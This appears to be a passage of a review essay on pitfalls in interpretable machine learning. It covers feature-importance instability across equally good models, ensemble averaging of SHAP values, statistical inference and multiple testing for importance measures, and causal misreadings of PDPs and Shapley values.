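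### Equally good models that disagree

Retraining can change an explanation without changing accuracy. Suppose two standard normal features are exact copies and Y equals their common value. Every model of the form w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂ predicts perfectly, but the PFI of X₁ is 2w², which is 2 for the model that uses only X₁, 0.5 for the one that uses both equally, and 0 for the one that uses only X₂. Leo Breiman described this multiplicity of good models in 2001 and named it after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

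Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin studied the effect in 2020 on data about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They examined the importance of each feature across a set of models that predicted about equally well. Models that gave less weight to criminal history gave more to race. Race may be unimportant to one of these models, but that does not establish that it is unimportant in the data.

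Molnar and colleagues recommend comparing the explanations of several good models and drawing only cautious conclusions when the explanations conflict. Domain experts can also choose among the models on other grounds, such as fairness or simplicity. In the COMPAS case, a developer could reduce a model's reliance on race with little or no loss of accuracy, but nobody would learn this from explaining a single model.

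The same problem affects explanations of one decision by one model. A rejected loan applicant might have succeeded by asking for a smaller, shorter loan, or by having a higher income and a steadier job. Methods that return several such counterfactuals are more informative, but a long list can overwhelm the applicant.

### Whether rankings survive retraining

Caraker and colleagues prove that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once if a model class has the Rashomon property. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the first is more important in the model. A stable ranking is the same for every model, and a complete ranking has no ties. The Rashomon property means that for any two features in a correlated group, the first is more important in some model and the second is more important in another, so a fixed ranking without ties must contradict one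 of those models.

They checked the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, and it is correct, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. They argue that the property holds when swapping the two features would leave the achievable accuracy unchanged and a randomised training procedure treats both alike. Real features are seldom exactly interchangeable in this way. Correlation alone is not enough, and the proof does not use it. Two independent features with identical effects would also swap places from one fit to the next. High correlation makes the swaps larger, because one feature can take over the other's role in the model.

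Their experiments fit this reading. In the breast cancer data, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance swapped order in 48 percent of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in 2 percent. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, no correlated pair was unstable, although one had a correlation of 0.86.

To find out how common the problem is, they trained 20 xgboost models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets, or 68 percent, at least one pair with a correlation above 0.5 was unstable. The share was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for those with 20 or more.

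A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair, so these figures show that instability is common, but not that most rankings are mostly wrong. Datasets with more pairs will also tend to count more often, because a pair whose minority order truly occurs in only 5 percent of fits still has about an 8 percent chance of crossing the threshold in 20 fits. Caraker and colleagues consider 68 percent a conservative estimate because the survey had limited statistical power. However, they give that power as 32 percent in one place and 60 percent in another, and chance crossings inflate the estimate.

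Even a few unstable pairs can matter a great deal to the people affected. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, the main reason given for rejection depended on which of 25 models the lender used for 43 percent of the rejected applicants. Fixing the random seed would hide this problem without solving it. In one test, Caraker and colleagues kept the seed constant and changed only the training rows, and 45 pairs were still unstable.

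### Averaging explanations or averaging models

Boosted trees are especially prone to this instability. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) propose that this is because each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to choose one of two correlated features, the remaining errors make later trees slightly more likely to choose it too, and its advantage accumulates. A single model of about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible rankings of any method they tested.

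Their remedy, DASH, trains 200 varied models, keeps up to 30 that are accurate and dissimilar, and averages their SHAP values. On the breast cancer data, it raised the stability of the ranking from 0.376 to 0.925. Most of the gain came from averaging, since averaging models that differed only in their random seeds already reached about 0.86. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the best single model already scored 0.958, and DASH scored only about 0.98.

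The number of models needed can be large. For the least stable breast cancer pair, Caraker and colleagues found that averages over 10 models changed order about 45 percent of the time, as often as single models did. Averages over 25 models changed order 30 percent of the time. They report no reversals for averages over 50, but they had only 50 models, so there was apparently only one such average and no other to compare it with.

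Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, recommend averaging the models' predictions and then explaining the combined model. Their main case is leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO), the rise in error when the analyst retrains without a feature. They show that an imperfect model's excess error carries over into its LOCO score. Averaging the scores of many models leaves this bias in place, whereas averaging their predictions reduces the excess error. If the bias comes from differences between models, combining B models whose outputs have correlation ρ multiplies the bias by ρ + (1 − ρ)/B. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55.

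In simulations with 20 features, the combined model gave more accurate LOCO scores and separated useful from useless features better. The same held for SAGE. For PFI and CFI, combining the models made little difference, because both methods compare errors of the same model and the excess error cancels. The researchers also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 people. Ten models combined explained 62 percent of the variance, while the individual models averaged 54 percent. LOCO on the combined model identified two insulin-related proteins, while the averaged scores for these proteins were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

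Caraker and colleagues say their results challenge this advice, but the conflict is smaller than it appears. Their unstable model was a single sequence of 15,000 trees, not an average of independent models. Shapley values are also linear, so with the same background data, the average of several models' SHAP values equals the SHAP values of their averaged output. DASH averages the values row by row, so it effectively explains an ensemble too. For LOCO, whether the analyst averages the models before or after computing importance can change the result. The same is true of SHAP importance if the analyst takes absolute values before averaging over models.

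### Confidence intervals for SHAP

Repeated fits show how much an importance score varies, but not whether all the fits share a bias. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) constructs confidence intervals for the mean absolute and mean squared SHAP value that account for this bias. The intervals are for the SHAP values of the true regression function, which gives the expected outcome for each combination of features. If an overfitted model uses a feature that has no real effect, the value being estimated for that feature is therefore still zero.

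Computing SHAP for the fitted model and treating the average as an ordinary sample mean works only if the model's error shrinks faster than 1/√n, which is generally impossible even for a simple model of the right form. Whitehouse and colleagues add two correction terms that cancel the main effect of errors in the model and in the estimated SHAP values. For the mean squared SHAP value, it can then be enough for these errors to shrink somewhat faster than n^(−1/4). This is much easier to achieve, since for 10,000 rows n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and 1/√n is 0.01. For the mean absolute value, they also replace the kink at zero with a smooth curve that sharpens as the sample grows.

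The intervals still depend on strong conditions. The analyst must estimate how likely shuffled combinations of features are compared with real ones, and the theory excludes features that are exact copies of each other. The usual normal approximation also fails for a useless feature, because its SHAP value is zero everywhere. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the estimated variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it wider than necessary. They leave tests of whether a feature matters at all to future work.

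### Testing many features at once

Even a valid test produces false findings if an analyst applies it often enough. Suppose 50 features are all useless and the analyst tests each at the 5 percent level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92.3 percent, and the expected number is 2.5.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 50 features is tested at the 0.1 percent level. The chance of any false finding is then at most 5 percent, whether or not the tests are independent. Molnar and colleagues applied the correction to PIMP, a test for PFI, on data with two useful features and up to 998 useless ones. As they added features, the number of false findings grew considerably without the correction but only modestly with it. The corrected test still detected both useful features every time.

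Those two features had strong effects, so the experiment does not show how much the correction reduces the chance of detecting weaker ones. If a weaker feature's test statistic is normal with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, a two-sided test detects it 85 percent of the time at the 5 percent level, but only 39 percent of the time at the 0.1 percent level. The correction can also make computation a burden, because a test that gets its p-value by counting permutations needs at least 19,999 of them to reach the level required for 1,000 features.

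Knockoffs make a less strict promise, which is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. For each feature, the analyst generates a synthetic copy that relates to the other features as the original does but carries no extra information about the outcome. A model then receives both, and the analyst computes a score W that is positive when the original looks more important than its copy. For a useless feature, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W below −t therefore indicates how many of those above t are false. The analyst chooses the smallest t for which

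(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the acceptable rate. If 20 features lie above t and one lies below −t, the ratio is 2/20, which just satisfies a limit of 10 percent.

The 1 in the numerator means that at least 1/q features must pass before the method reports any. At a limit q of 10 percent, that is ten features, so knockoffs would usually report nothing in the chapter's experiment, which has two useful features. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) describes further limitations. The analyst must know the joint distribution of the features or estimate it well, and the copies must meet stricter conditions than the replacement values for CFI. Swapping copies into an existing black-box model and comparing its errors does not satisfy the theory.

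Their alternative works with any trained model and needs no separate test set. For each feature, they generate one replacement value from the other features and another from the other features plus the outcome. If the feature adds no information, both replacements have the same distribution, so neither should systematically give the lower error. In simulations with 300 rows and 50 features, the method found more of the useful features than a comparable test that had to set data aside. The exact guarantee of error control assumes that the analyst knows the average value of each feature given the others, with and without the outcome. When these averages are estimated, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the two error distributions grow close under certain conditions, but they only conjecture that the error control still holds.

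## Causal misreading and the chapter's influence on practice

A feature can pass a valid test of importance without being a cause of the outcome. A model learns whatever helps it predict, and effects of the outcome often help as much as its causes. *If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, a doctoral thesis by chapter coauthor König (2023), gives an example from medicine. Symptoms help a doctor diagnose a disease, but treating them leaves the disease unaffected.

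Models also use features that are neither causes nor effects of the outcome but help reconstruct unrecorded influences. Even if a model used only direct causes, its response to a change in one feature could differ from what happens in reality. For example, someone who takes up running may also lose weight and sleep better, but a PDP of exercise leaves weight and sleep unchanged.

### A regression that predicts well and misleads about causes

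Molnar and colleagues simulated data from a known causal structure with five features, in which every direct influence has a strength of 1 and every noise term a variance of 1. A linear regression explained 94.3 percent of the variance in the outcome Y:

ŷ = 0.329·x₁ + 0.323·x₂ − 0.327·x₃ + 0.342·x₄ + 0.334·x₅

The five coefficients are almost equal in size, but X₃, X₄ and X₅ do not cause Y.

A simple structure reproduces these numbers: X₁ influences X₂, both influence Y, Y influences X₄ and X₅, and X₃ influences X₄. (Swapping X₁ with X₂, or X₄ with X₅, would fit equally well.) Then x₁ + x₂, x₄ − x₃ and x₅ are three equally noisy estimates of Y, and the best prediction is their average. Every coefficient is therefore 1/3 in size, and the model explains 94.4 percent of the variance. X₃ has a negative coefficient because subtracting it removes its influence from X₄.

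The table compares the model with what would happen if somebody raised each feature by 1.

| Feature | Role | Coefficient | PFI | Resulting change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Causes Y directly and through X₂ | 1/3 | 0.22 | 2 |
| X₂ | Causes Y | 1/3 | 0.44 | 1 |
| X₃ | Causes X₄ | −1/3 | 0.22 | 0 |
| X₄ | Effect of Y | 1/3 | 1.78 | 0 |
| X₅ | Effect of Y | 1/3 | 1.56 | 0 |

The two features caused by Y have by far the highest permutation feature importance (PFI), although changing them would not change Y. Changing X₁ would affect Y the most, but X₁ ties for the lowest PFI.

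The analyst could not have told from test scores which coefficients were correct causal effects. A regression on X₁ and X₂ alone explains only 83 percent of the variance, but its coefficient of 1 for X₂ is the correct causal effect. Its coefficient for X₁ is also 1, which misses the half of the effect that passes through X₂. A regression on X₁ alone is the least accurate of the three models, explaining 67 percent of the variance, but it is the only one that gives the full effect of X₁, which is 2.

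### When a PDP shows a causal effect

Molnar and colleagues allow some causal readings. Citing Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie, they write that a PDP shows a feature's average causal effect if the model predicts well and the other features are a valid adjustment set. A set is valid if holding its features fixed removes any association between the feature of interest and the outcome that the feature's effect did not produce, while leaving that effect intact. As a rule, the set has to account for common causes of the feature and the outcome, and must not contain anything the feature affects.

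In an example from König's thesis, mosquitoes drive tourists away, but summer brings both mosquitoes and tourists. To put numbers on it, suppose a resort earns 100 in a summer week with few mosquitoes and 90 in one with many, and 40 and 30 in the corresponding winter weeks. Half the weeks are in summer, and mosquitoes are plentiful in 80 percent of summer weeks and 20 percent of winter weeks. The resort then earns an average of 78 in weeks with many mosquitoes and 52 in weeks with few.

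If mosquitoes are the model's only feature, their PDP rises by 26. If the model also includes the season, the PDP falls by 10, from an average of 70 to 60, which is the true effect. Now suppose mosquitoes reduce income only by keeping visitors away, and the analyst adds the number of visitors to the model. The PDP of mosquitoes becomes flat because it holds the number of visitors constant. Adding visitors invalidates the causal reading that adding the season had made valid, although both features may improve the predictions.

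An adjustment set can be valid for one feature and not for another, as with X₂ and X₁ above, so an analyst who produces PDPs for every feature of one model usually cannot read them all causally. Analysts generally cannot confirm from the data alone that a set is valid, because a missing common cause does not necessarily raise the test error. Joshua Loftus presents causal dependence plots, which generalise the PDP to account for how features depend on each other in the real world, but these also require causal knowledge.

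### Collider bias in Shapley values

In the regression, X₃ on its own is not associated with Y. It helps predict Y only when the model also includes X₄, which X₃ and Y both influence. A variable with two such causes is called a collider, and holding it fixed creates an association between its causes. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how this can distort conditional Shapley values, which are calculated from the expected outcome given the known features.

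In their example, a patient ignores the instruction to skip breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate eaten at breakfast and Y is 1 for the 15 percent of patients with diabetes. C averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent.

At a reading of 135, the probability of diabetes is 66 percent if the patient ate an average breakfast, but only 3 percent if C was 85, because the meal already explains the high reading. The model uses C correctly, but high values of C receive negative Shapley values, so a careless reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

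The remedy that Martin and Haufe propose, cc-Shapley, changes what it means for the other features to be known. Instead of observing them, the calculation treats them as if somebody had set their values:

I(Xⱼ) = E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Here do(S) means that an intervention sets the features in S, cutting them off from their usual causes. Terms with do(S) replace the ordinary ones in the Shapley formula. If somebody set the glucose reading by hand, it would carry no information about breakfast or diabetes, so C gets a value of zero. Martin and Haufe prove that, with a correct causal graph, a feature with no open connection to the outcome always gets zero.

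After the correction, the values no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, as ordinary Shapley values do. For a patient with G = 135 and C = 85, the predicted probability of diabetes is 11.6 percentage points below the average of 15 percent. Ordinary Shapley values divide this difference into +5.2 for glucose and −16.8 for breakfast, while the cc-Shapley values are +5.2 and 0. The cc-Shapley values are more informative about how each feature relates to diabetes, but they no longer account for the prediction, so they would be a poor choice for explaining to this patient why the model predicts a low probability of diabetes.

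They also do not measure causal effects. Glucose gets a positive value although it is a result of diabetes in this example, and lowering the reading would not cure the disease. An earlier method, do-Shapley, intervenes on the feature of interest as well. Martin and Haufe point out that it assigns no relevance to any feature when all the features are effects of the outcome. That result is correct when looking for a treatment but useless for evaluating a diagnostic test.

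In a second simulation, the risk of diabetes rose with body mass index. Conditional Shapley values nevertheless gave high body mass index a negative relevance for diabetes, while the cc-Shapley values were positive. Martin and Haufe also applied the method to measurements of proteins whose causal relations are considered known. For two proteins, the cc-Shapley values were closer than ordinary Shapley values to each protein's relevance by itself. The protein result is weaker evidence, since a feature's relevance by itself is not always the right standard.

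The main obstacle is that the analyst must know the causal graph and assume there are no hidden common causes. In 3,000 simulated linear systems, an algorithm recovered the graph from the data, but it relied on linear relationships and non-normal noise. In most applications the graph has to come from expert knowledge. The method also requires a lot of computation, because the basic procedure fits two models for each combination of a feature and a set of the others, and eight features give 1,024 combinations.

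### How business researchers read SHAP and LIME

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, a survey of business research by Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), examined more than 700 papers from 2018 to 2024 that cited SHAP or LIME. Of these, 150 used one of the tools to explain a model, including 109 in leading journals. In about 63 of the 150 (42 percent), the researchers went beyond what the tools compute and drew conclusions about the data, not just the model.

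Some of these papers stated that a feature had a positive or negative effect on the outcome. Others ranked features by their importance for the outcome or named the most influential ones. One reported which factors drive hotel guests' satisfaction and advised managers to plan their services accordingly. Another recommended a machine learning model with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS", the standard method for fitting a linear regression.

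Ragodos and colleagues are concerned with marginal effects, meaning how the outcome changes with a feature in the data. These effects need not be causal, so the 42 percent is not a count of causal errors. It is also not a count of errors in general, because a conclusion about the data can be correct when the model fits the data-generating process well, according to the chapter.

Ragodos and colleagues tested how reliable such conclusions are by simulating data from linear rules and checking whether SHAP and LIME recovered the signs of the effects, their ranking and the most important features. The explanations typically failed, even on the signs, and did worse as the number of features grew. They failed even when the features were independent, the model had all the relevant ones and its predictions were accurate.

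The definition of SHAP values explains much of this. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its slope times the difference between its value and its mean. Suppose each square metre adds 2,000 dollars to the price of a house and the average house has 100 square metres. A house with 80 square metres gets a SHAP value of −40,000 for size, even though size raises the price. If a feature is distributed symmetrically around its mean, its SHAP value would have the same sign as the slope in only half the rows, even with a perfect model.

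The test is therefore somewhat unfair to SHAP. Analysts often colour SHAP plots by the feature's value, and in such a plot negative SHAP values for small houses correctly suggest that size raises the price. Ragodos and colleagues recommend dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean, which here gives −40,000 / −20 = 2,000. Averaging explanations over several accurate models also helped, but combining SHAP with LIME did not.

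Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use such explanations to propose hypotheses about data, and test those hypotheses by other means. This rule is stricter than the chapter's position. It seems right for raw SHAP values, which differ from marginal effects even when the model is perfect. It is less convincing for PDPs, which they did not test, since the PDP of a perfect linear model has exactly the right slope.

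### Matching importance measures to questions

Ewald and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the chapter, give analysts more help choosing an importance measure than the chapter does. They cite a study by Krishna and coauthors in which practitioners chose between explanation methods mostly for superficial reasons, such as the year of publication or whether the output matched their intuition. The guide by Ewald and colleagues instead starts with three questions about a feature.

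| Question | Suitable measures |
|---|---|
| Does the feature alone carry information about the outcome? | Accuracy of a model trained on that feature only; conditional SAGE for that feature only |
| Does it add information to all the other features? | CFI; LOCO |
| Does it add information to a chosen group of features? | Retraining on the group with and without the feature; relative feature importance, which resamples the feature to fit the group |

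PFI can answer the question about a feature alone only if the feature is independent of the others among cases with the same outcome. Relative feature importance requires a similar assumption. Most of the other measures require the best possible model. CFI does not require one for a positive finding, since in theory a nonzero score always means that the feature adds information.

A score of zero is harder to interpret because the feature may still be related to the outcome. If a feature affects only how widely the outcome varies and not its average, the best model under squared error ignores it, so its conditional feature importance (CFI) is zero.

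The guide's simulation shows that small scores are easy to misread. X₃ is a standard normal feature, and X₄ equals X₃ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcome is Y = X₄ + X₅ + X₄·X₅ plus noise of the same size. X₄ adds information to the other features because it directly determines Y and X₃ only approximates it, yet Ewald and colleagues state that only X₅ does. For a perfect model, the CFI of X₄ is 0.04 and that of X₅ is 4.02, so X₄'s score looks like zero on a chart scaled to the largest score. But the model's error is only 0.01, and the best model without X₄ would have three times that error.

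None of the guide's questions is about causes. In the regression with five features, X₄ and X₅ carry information about Y, both on their own and in addition to all the other features, but neither causes Y. An analyst who follows the guide correctly can learn which features are worth measuring and still not know which ones to change to affect Y.

### Where the warnings have spread

The clearest evidence of the chapter's influence is in teaching at LMU Munich. SLDS LMU's slides for a course on interpretable machine learning cite the 2021 preprint and keep its three sources of error. They reduce the fourteen pitfalls to six warnings, leaving out multiple testing and most of the discussion of causality. The slides remind students to be careful about causality and to ask whether they want to understand the model or the process behind the data.

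König included the chapter among the seven papers of his thesis and said it was meant to raise awareness in a broader audience. The course, the thesis and the guide by Ewald and colleagues all come from the group behind the chapter. They show that the group built on its own work, but they provide little evidence of whether anyone else changed their practice.

Users of popular software can find similar warnings without reading the chapter. SHAP's documentation includes *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP's developer, Scott Lundberg. They warn against assuming that interpretation tools can identify which features decision makers should manipulate to change an outcome. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, contains a worked example titled *Failure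 of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*.

Such pages probably reach more practitioners than a book chapter does, because people consult them while running the analysis. But they are poor evidence of the chapter's influence, because the point they make is older than the chapter. The 2020 version by Molnar and colleagues already cited Zachary Lipton's 2018 criticism that interpretable machine learning fails to deliver causal conclusions. Martin and Haufe cite a 2023 paper on misconceptions in the field by Freiesleben and König, who also co-wrote the chapter. The group's arguments have reached other researchers, though in this case through a later paper.

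Citations don't show whether people follow the advice. Neither does the 42 percent figure from the survey by Ragodos and colleagues, because it combines papers from before and after the chapter appeared. A breakdown by year would be more informative, although a decline could have other causes. Default settings in software would be easier to check. The 2020 version recommended against evenly spaced grids for effect curves and cited three packages that used them by default: pdp, scikit-learn and Molnar's own iml. If their developers changed that default, users who kept the new setting would follow the advice even if they hadn't read it.
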